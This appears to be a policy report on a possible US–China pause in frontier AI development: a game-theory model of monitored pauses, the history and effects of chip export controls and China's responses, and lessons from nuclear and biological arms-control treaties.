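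Governments might want much more certainty than the minimum monitoring provides, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% with a 12-month window would require about 0.19 detections a month and lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

It is also unclear whether real inspectors could achieve even the minimum. In the model, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. If the leader had a million H100s, that would be about 17,000 chips, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say a government might be able to hide. Gan assumes copying takes no compute, so a real programme would need more chips and be somewhat easier to find.

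### Why the pause runs out

During the pause, neither country's AI improves and the gap between them stays the same. But compute keeps growing, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up faster and leaves its rival less time to respond.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detections needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
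|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window reaches 6.89 months and monitoring uses up the full 1.5, so the pause is worth no more than a race. By month 24, governments could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than do the monitoring required.

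The response window shrinks whenever compute keeps growing during a pause, so that part of the result is much more certain than the date. Gan also tries the simulation's own risks, which are 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. Because a race is so dangerous in this case, the leader would at first rather let cheating go unanswered than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation gains so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

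The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and passes the leader's frozen AI, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. Cheating like this would therefore help the follower only if its secret lead were useful immediately, for example in a cyberattack or a war.

An agreement is harder to reach when both sides have equal compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement to begin at the assumed cost of monitoring. By this reasoning, a pause would be easier to arrange while China is short of chips, though an agreement that gave China more chips would let it cheat faster.

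Reducing the resources that monitoring uses would help a great deal. If monitoring used half as many, the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months and the planned 36-month pause would hold until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Halving the resources would also make an agreement possible between the two countries with equal compute. If monitoring used twice as many, a pause could never begin. Gan counts only these resources, so the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe would add to the burden of monitoring and shorten the pause.

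A quick response matters almost as much. The agreement would hold only until month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart its programme, and until month 10.9 if it needed two. Each country would therefore have a reason to keep its researchers and data centres ready to resume work, which the other might see as preparation for cheating.

The governments could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. The same cut would lower the assumed 10% risk to 6.8% and raise the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting, and each country will pay slightly more to prevent it. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. The cost of checking the research would cancel some of this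 gain unless the same inspections covered both the research and the pause.

Even then, the pause would be much shorter than the five years in Plan A. A longer one would probably also need a limit on new chips and data centres. In Gan's model, the pause ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9 if compute doubles every three months rather than every six, so slower growth should make it last longer. But freezing the supply of compute would preserve America's advantage in chips, which Beijing would be reluctant to accept.

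## Do export controls and the wider rivalry rule out an agreement?

Export controls have not stopped the United States and China from agreeing on small steps. The two governments arranged AI talks and an incident channel while the controls were in force, and China pledged more cooperation on AI three days after Washington announced tighter controls in November 2026. An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to reach, because each government thinks it has a good chance of ending up ahead of the other. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments, but so far it has relaxed them only for commercial and diplomatic reasons.

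### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in October 2023. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

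In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to more chip-making tools. The United States also blacklisted companies throughout China's chip supply chain, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April, it had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision within months.

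Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the Commerce Department tried to stop this. Under a rule it announced on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

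The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 750 chips would take about seven weeks to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations would take more than 40 years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and small models, but they will struggle to rent enough for a frontier model unless they get a licence or spread the work over many unconnected sites.

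The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

### Chips that Washington allows and Beijing keeps out

The United States was restricting some chips while allowing China to buy others. After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, and officials began to judge each application on its merits instead of refusing by default.

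Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half of the manufacturer's sales to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. None of the conditions concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train. The official justification was also commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said in a BIS press release that controlled sales would strengthen America's technology industry.

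Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family. But Nvidia had stopped shipping them by 17 November and did not explain why, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports.

Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips instead, according to The Straits Times. But AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Beijing's import limits therefore seem to matter more than any lack of interest among Chinese companies.

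At 10¹⁵ calculations a second each, 10,000 of these chips would need about three years for a run of 10²⁷ calculations, while all 600,000 would need less than three weeks. Beijing has therefore kept its developers short of compute that Washington was willing to sell them, apparently because it cares more about ending China's dependence on American chips.

### China's countermeasures

China has responded to American controls mainly by limiting exports of minerals that chip-makers and weapons manufacturers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's new chip rules. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare earth elements, and extended them in October. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says these controls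 helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so American manufacturers have few alternatives.

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea in October 2025, and China suspended many of its restrictions the following month. The November 2026 chip rule strained the truce. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027.

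Even during the suspension, exporters need licences for these minerals and can't supply American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The tariff truce and the pause on wider rare earth controls both expire on 10 January, five weeks before the deadline for data centres to get licences. The two governments will therefore have to discuss chips and minerals together this winter, whether or not they discuss AI safety.

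### Disputes over distillation and access to models

Chinese companies can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company has long campaigned for strict chip controls.

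If distillation is as useful as the Institute for Progress estimates, stopping it might slow Chinese developers more than further limits on chips would. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying held the follower back more than halving the growth of its research capacity. But copying is hard to stop, because a company collecting training data can spread its questions across thousands of accounts that look like they belong to ordinary customers.

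The American government has mostly left this problem to the companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights (their trained parameters). Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule formally removed that control. The control would not have prevented distillation, because distillation needs only a model's answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are mostly Chinese-owned.

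These limits could hinder a safety agreement. American officials can download China's open-weight models and test them freely. Chinese officials who want to test Claude would need access that Anthropic doesn't sell to them, and Anthropic might fear that they would pass Claude's answers to Chinese developers. An agreement on testing would therefore need special accounts for evaluators, perhaps with a cap on the number of questions. Safety tests would probably need far fewer than 16 million exchanges, so a cap could prevent large-scale copying without making the tests useless.

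### Do controls give American developers room to slow down?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls keep China behind, so American developers can take more care without losing first place. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it could get as much compute as it wanted. Evidence from 2026 supports him. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and Moonshot expects its releases to take twice as long if it loses its rented chips.

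It is harder to say how much of the lead the controls explain, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, when they were already in force, and can't show what the gap would have been without them. Since then, China's lag has averaged seven months and has not clearly grown as Washington added restrictions. The controls may have stopped China from closing the gap, but they haven't yet pushed it much further behind. The November rule is too recent to have affected any released model.

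A lead also helps safety only if developers use it to slow down. Amodei wants them to, but Bessent treats the lead as something to preserve, and Qian found that people in Washington couldn't say how large a lead they would need to feel comfortable. Export controls make a slowdown less risky for the United States, but they don't give any company a reason to slow down while its competitors continue.

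Another argument for the controls is that they make compute easier to count. An inspector would want to know who owns each group of chips, where it is and who uses it, and licences produce some of this information. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Those records could later help inspectors check compliance with an agreement.

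But this is an argument for licensing sales rather than banning them. If Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to Tencent under licence, American officials know about all of them. If American officials refuse the licence, Tencent may buy Huawei chips or smuggled ones without their knowledge. American policymakers are already investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

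Finally, supporters hope the controls will give Beijing a reason to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping further controls is "very important for China". She thinks this is why Xi received Trump so warmly in Shenzhen. So the controls seem to get China to negotiate, though mainly to protect the trade truce. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and it did not link AI cooperation to the controls.

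### Do they make Beijing less willing to cooperate?

Critics think the controls convince Chinese officials that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back. The 2025 Cairo Review essay argued that American policy had blocked progress towards international safety rules and would keep doing so, because no global rules can work without China.

Washington's explanations have made this suspicion more reasonable. In 2023 BIS emphasised military advantage, but the November 2026 rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, as Johnson reports, whether or not they work for an army. According to the essay, all of China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. That may be largely true, but an army can use a general-purpose model built by a civilian company, so the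 distinction won't satisfy Washington.

Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He also pushed through the rule on rented chips, according to a Politico report relayed in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. A Chinese official listening to his ideas about safety testing would have good reason to wonder whether he has other aims. On the other hand, someone who handles both subjects is well placed to offer a trade between them.

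China's behaviour so far doesn't support the strongest version of the critics' argument. China attended the Geneva talks in 2024 while the controls were in force, though it used the talks partly to complain about them. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in 2026. The Foreign Ministry called the November rule "economic coercion", but neither it nor the Commerce Ministry threatened to leave the AI talks in its main public response. The controls may still have made those talks less productive. The two governments haven't announced a separate November round, but there is no public evidence that the chip rule was the reason.

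The critics are more convincing when they say that the controls encourage a separate Chinese chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument when he lobbied for the H200 licences, saying that shutting out American chip-makers would help their Chinese competitors. Meituan has already trained a large model on Chinese chips, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. A separate industry would make an agreement harder to verify, because TSMC's production is relatively easy to track, while inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count chips made in Chinese factories.

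Relaxing the controls may no longer weaken China's drive for chip independence. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. If China now wants independence whatever the United States does, the controls still limit its compute in the meantime and do less additional damage to monitoring. But the controls may well have created that drive, and a government that had once lost access to American chips would be unwise to rely on them again.

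### Should Washington trade controls for safety?

Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in return for safety promises, because he expects safety work done as a concession to be half-hearted. If a Chinese laboratory tested its models only to get more chips, it could choose easy tests and report good results. The United States would then have allowed China more computing power in return for test results that showed little about safety.

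Scher and colleagues disagree. Their draft treaty would deny AI chips to most countries outside it, so most countries would have to accept its limits to get chips. Compliance would also be easier to check than whether developers test their models well, because members would have to keep their chips in monitored sites and stay below a fixed limit on training. Sheehan's objection is much weaker against this kind of agreement.

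Amodei has supported a broader bargain while opposing chip sales. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that democracies could isolate their worst adversaries until those countries were better off accepting the same terms as everyone else, which were to stop competing with the democracies in return for the benefits of AI. The Cairo Review essay quotes part of this passage and predicts a "rude awakening" about superpower politics for anyone who relies on it, citing a possible Chinese move against Taiwan as an example.

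The terms of such a trade would also be hard to set. Beijing's refusal to import H200s in bulk suggests that it wouldn't concede much to get more of them. It would probably value newer chips, rented compute or chip-making equipment more, but these would also shorten America's lead the most, and could shorten a joint pause too.

Rented compute may be the most practical thing to offer. Once Nvidia has delivered a chip to Shanghai, Washington can't easily take it back, but a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule already requires such data centres to have a licence to serve large Chinese customers. The Commerce Department could grant licences on condition that the customer passes agreed safety tests before releasing a model trained there. Chinese developers would get compute they want, and American developers would know that some of their rivals had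 to meet a minimum standard.

The condition would not cover models trained inside China, so developers might train their most dangerous models there to avoid the tests. Beijing might also reject it as the "long-arm jurisdiction" it accused Washington of in November. Beijing would find the condition easier to accept if the two governments had written the tests together and American developers had to pass them as well.

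China would also need to believe that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. The Trump administration banned H20 sales and then permitted them, licensed H200s, and ten months later restricted rented chips. CNA reports that Trump has since suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. If Beijing expects to get them anyway, it has less reason to make safety commitments in exchange for them.

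Congress could make American promises even less reliable. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump is now less able to deliver what he has promised. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has criticised the administration for doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. Small exchanges that each side can quickly reverse would suit this level of trust better than one large bargain. For instance, Washington could grant a few data centres six-month licences and renew them if the tests went well.

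### Why a country that expects to win keeps going

Easing chip export controls in exchange for safety commitments would not settle which country ends up with the most powerful AI. A country has little reason to stop if it expects to win, or to accept second place if it expects to catch up. If the two governments disagree enough about their chances, this would prevent an agreement even if one is less confident than the other.

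Suppose the two countries could divide a prize worth 1 between them in any proportion, and that doing so would remove the risk of a catastrophe. If they race instead, there is a risk *r* of a catastrophe that costs each of them *C*. A country that thinks it would win with probability *p* expects to get (1 − *r*)*p* − *rC* from racing, and will accept any share worth at least that much. An agreement is possible only if the two minimum shares add up to no more than 1:

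(1 − *r*)(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − 2*rC* ≤ 1

Here *p*₁ is the United States' estimate of its own chance of winning, and *p*₂ is China's estimate of its own chance. With a 5% risk of catastrophe and *C* equal to 1, a United States that is 90% confident would want at least 0.805 of the prize, and a China that is 40% confident would want at least 0.33. These shares add up to 1.135, which is more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. The table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a division to satisfy both.

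| America's confidence that it will win | China's confidence that it will win | *C* needed if the risk is 5% | *C* needed if the risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | None | None |
| 90% | 40% | 2.35 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 60% | 4.25 | 0.92 |

In the first row the two countries agree about who is likely to win, so a deal is always possible, although the United States would get most of the prize. In the other rows their confidence adds up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be too optimistic. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that both countries would keep to the division. If either doubted this, they would find it harder to agree.

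The two governments do seem to disagree in this way. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", while Chinese experts quoted by Global Times say the new curbs won't stop China's steady progress in AI. Chip controls could narrow the disagreement if they made China's disadvantage obvious to Beijing, or widen it if Washington overestimated their effect while Beijing trusted Huawei to replace the missing chips.

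Better evidence may come in 2027, when Paul Triolo expects it to become clear how well Chinese hardware handles long training runs. Poor results may make Beijing less confident and good results may do the same to Washington, so either could make an agreement easier. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two countries that discovered they were almost level would be more tempted to cut corners on safety.

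### Military uses and Taiwan

Military power is the hardest part of the prize to divide. If AI helped the United States find every weakness in China's computer networks, China would be less safe however much money it received. A government that worries about this may reject a division that otherwise looks fair. Both governments already treat military uses as a special case. China kept its ban on mineral exports to American military users throughout the trade truce, and the United States has justified its chip controls on military grounds from the start.

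The fear of losing could also lead to an attack. The Cairo Review essay warns that as companies approach AGI, neither government will be sure how close the other is, and one might launch a cyberattack or military strike on the data centres that train its rival's best models. For this to happen, a government would only have to believe its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Taiwan increases this danger because TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors there. The essay argues that if Beijing thought American companies were about to build AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. The controls arguably raise this risk. If China could buy TSMC's best chips, starting a war would cut off its own supply. It would lose much less if it depended on Huawei.

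This argument is plausible but speculative. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and a war would do enormous military and economic damage whatever happened to the factories. Still, a pause might not survive a crisis over Taiwan, because each government would want the most capable AI it could get and would be tempted to restart development despite the agreement.

### The shared interest in keeping control

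The usual reply is that a country gains nothing by winning if it can't control what it has built. Amodei made a similar point in 2017, warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In the middle row of the table, when the risk of catastrophe rises from 5% to 15%, the loss from a catastrophe needed for an agreement falls from 2.35 to 0.35, even though neither country has become less confident of winning.

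This works only if both governments believe the risk is high. Zhu Feng, who heads international studies at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. An American official who thinks loss of control is unlikely would see little reason to disagree with that choice. Neither government has published an estimate of the risk, so outsiders can't tell which row or column of the table is closest to each government's view.

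Some agreements don't require the two governments to settle who would win. If both required the same safety tests before release, each could still try to get ahead, and the United States could keep its chip controls. Each would only have to think that the tests would harm it less than the accidents they were likely to prevent.

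## What did arms-control agreements do to the races they covered?

Nuclear arms-control agreements made accidental war less likely, capped some weapons and eventually helped to remove thousands of them. But they rarely ended a race outright, because countries kept competing in whatever the agreements didn't cover. The agreements that brought the largest cuts included inspections, which the Soviet Union had refused for years. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

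| Agreement | What it limited | Means of checking | Effect on the race | Where competition continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing | None needed | None | Everywhere |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Missile launchers | Satellites and other remote sensing | Stopped growth in launchers | Warheads per missile, bombers |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Satellites and other remote sensing | Kept defences small for 30 years | Offensive weapons |
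| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections and satellites | Removed them for a generation | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Inspections and satellites | Large cuts, with binding limits until 2026 | Short-range and new types of weapon |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | None | The Soviet programme grew | Secret laboratories |

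### A hotline that limited nothing

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had to rely on slow diplomatic messages. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

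*Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent a misunderstanding about the movements of the US fleet in the Mediterranean. The two countries used the hotline again in the 1973 war and modernised it several times.

The hotline did nothing to slow the arms race. A U.S. Department of Defense history describes a concerted Soviet build-up of long-range missiles that began in about 1962 and continued throughout the decade. The White House (1963) had called the hotline a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but they then moved their tests underground. The hotline may not have led to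 the test ban, because the missile crisis had given the countries a reason for both agreements.

The AI incident channel has a similar purpose to the hotline. Critics object that Washington and Beijing haven't defined an incident, which is also true of emergencies under the hotline. In 1962 American negotiators argued that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. But leaders usually know where their own fleets are, while an AI channel may depend on a company first noticing what its software has done.

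### SALT I and the move to multiple warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), between the United States and the Soviet Union, produced two agreements in May 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later 100, for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, stopped both countries from building new silos for intercontinental missiles. It also capped the number of missile submarines and their launch tubes.

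The Interim Agreement halted one part of the race. FAS's *SALT 1* reports that Soviet intercontinental missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, with about 200 more going into service each year. The United States had added none since 1967. The United States accepted a limit of 1,710 launchers, compared with 2,348 for the Soviet Union, partly because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not limit.

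The United States was also ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The agreement didn't limit MIRVs. With three warheads each, the 1,710 American missiles would have carried 5,130 warheads without any new launchers. Both countries went on adding warheads, and the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that this seriously undercut the value of the limits. Similarly, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which encouraged navies to build cruisers.

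Timing helps explain the omission. The talks were due to begin in autumn 1968 but started a year later. In the meantime the United States successfully tested MIRVs, about five years before the Soviet Union, which gave it a lead to protect. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a history published by the Wilson Center, calls this "the MIRV mistake" and describes a struggle in 1969 between Nixon's White House and the government's arms-control agency over whether to stop the arms race where it stood. Once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too, its larger missiles could carry more of them. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a framework capping each side at 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, as NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records. They signed the treaty in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

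Verification methods also influenced what the agreements limited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage. The governments therefore relied on satellites and other remote sensing, which could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried.

A limit on AI chips or training calculations is attractive for the same reason, because inspectors can count chips. It also has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods let a fixed stock of chips do three times as much after a year. That has much the same effect as replacing single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones.

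The ABM Treaty did better than the Interim Agreement. The encyclopedia entry *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* treats only the first as significant arms control. Neither country built a nationwide missile defence before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The treaty also removed one reason to build offensive missiles, since a country facing a strong defence would want enough missiles to overwhelm it. For AI, this suggests looking for limits that reduce a rival's reasons to hurry, as well as limits on what is easiest to count.

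### Inspections and large reductions

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The following October they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over American plans for missile defence, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. In 1987 they signed a narrower agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

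The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, then cut each side's long-range weapons to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. The treaties used different counting rules, but both sides did reduce their arsenals.

Countries checked these limits with simple methods. Each country told the other how many weapons it had and where they were. Inspectors then visited a sample of the declared sites, between 10 and 28 a year depending on the treaty, and mostly counted and measured what they found. At three missile factories, up to 30 monitors lived nearby and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count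 them without seeing their design. The satellites used for verification in 1972 could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

The end of the Cold War and the expense of keeping large arsenals also contributed to the cuts. Baker describes a 2002 treaty that had no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies thought they couldn't confidently check Russia's compliance once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because of the cost of its weapons. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said that legal limits restrained any Russian attempt to deploy more weapons, in an ABC News report carried in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

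The INF Treaty collapsed even though, in Baker's tentative judgment, American monitoring had been adequate. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. The accusation didn't get Russia to give up the missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the weapons the United States had given up.

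New START ended too when it expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

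Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). He also objected that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Nor did the treaty cover Poseidon, a new Russian nuclear-powered torpedo.

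There is still no replacement. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they repeated the 1985 declaration and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

### How long inspections took to mature

The INF Treaty, the first of these agreements with extensive inspections, came fifteen years after SALT I. Four years later, START I extended inspections to long-range missiles, which mattered more to both countries. Baker thinks this order was important because governments learned from inspections of less sensitive weapons that they could tolerate foreign inspectors.

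The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't make them, took even longer. Its first system covered only research reactors and similar facilities. By the 1970s it was inspecting all the nuclear material that member countries declared, but it had little power to look for secret sites. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find those, that most countries couldn't build everything they needed, and that governments would never accept inspectors with wider access.

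Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon in secret, using buildings next to ones that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited. The agency learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then negotiated stronger agreements, which let inspectors visit a much wider range of sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. The first countries accepted them in the late 1990s, about 40 years after the agency's founding, and many still haven't.

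Baker finds no known major failures of the strongest inspection systems, but few countries have tried to cheat under them. The weaker IAEA system, whose main flaw was that inspectors could visit only declared sites, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would have the same flaw.

Verification of an AI agreement would also have much less time to improve. In Gan's worked example, a pause in AI development stops being worth its monitoring costs after 19 months, so governments would need working inspections before a pause began. The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty offers a precedent. It still isn't in force, but countries began building a global network of about 300 sensor stations to enforce it, and the network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Governments could similarly practise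 counting chips and visiting data centres before they agreed on any limit.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, a month before the SALT agreements. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but allows work with dangerous germs for medicine, protection and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

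The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. The wider Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Outsiders had clues about the Soviet programme but no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Although the convention's ban looked complete on paper, for about 17 years after it came into force it restrained the United States far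 more than the Soviet Union.

Fear of inspections was one reason there was no remedy. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't reliably catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Inspectors need to see a great deal to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, which creates the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

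The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is a warning for AI agreements that rely on promises. It doesn't show that inspections would have failed, and most members seem to have complied, so the convention wasn't necessarily worthless. A country is more likely to keep a promise without inspections if it doesn't much want the weapon, but both Washington and Beijing regard advanced AI as hard to do without.

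### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments bought nuclear missiles, so a government that wanted fewer could buy fewer. Most frontier AI developers raise their own money and sell to the public, so the US government would need power over these private companies to carry out an agreement. Governments have faced this obstacle before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they make the operators of nuclear power plants keep records and admit inspectors.

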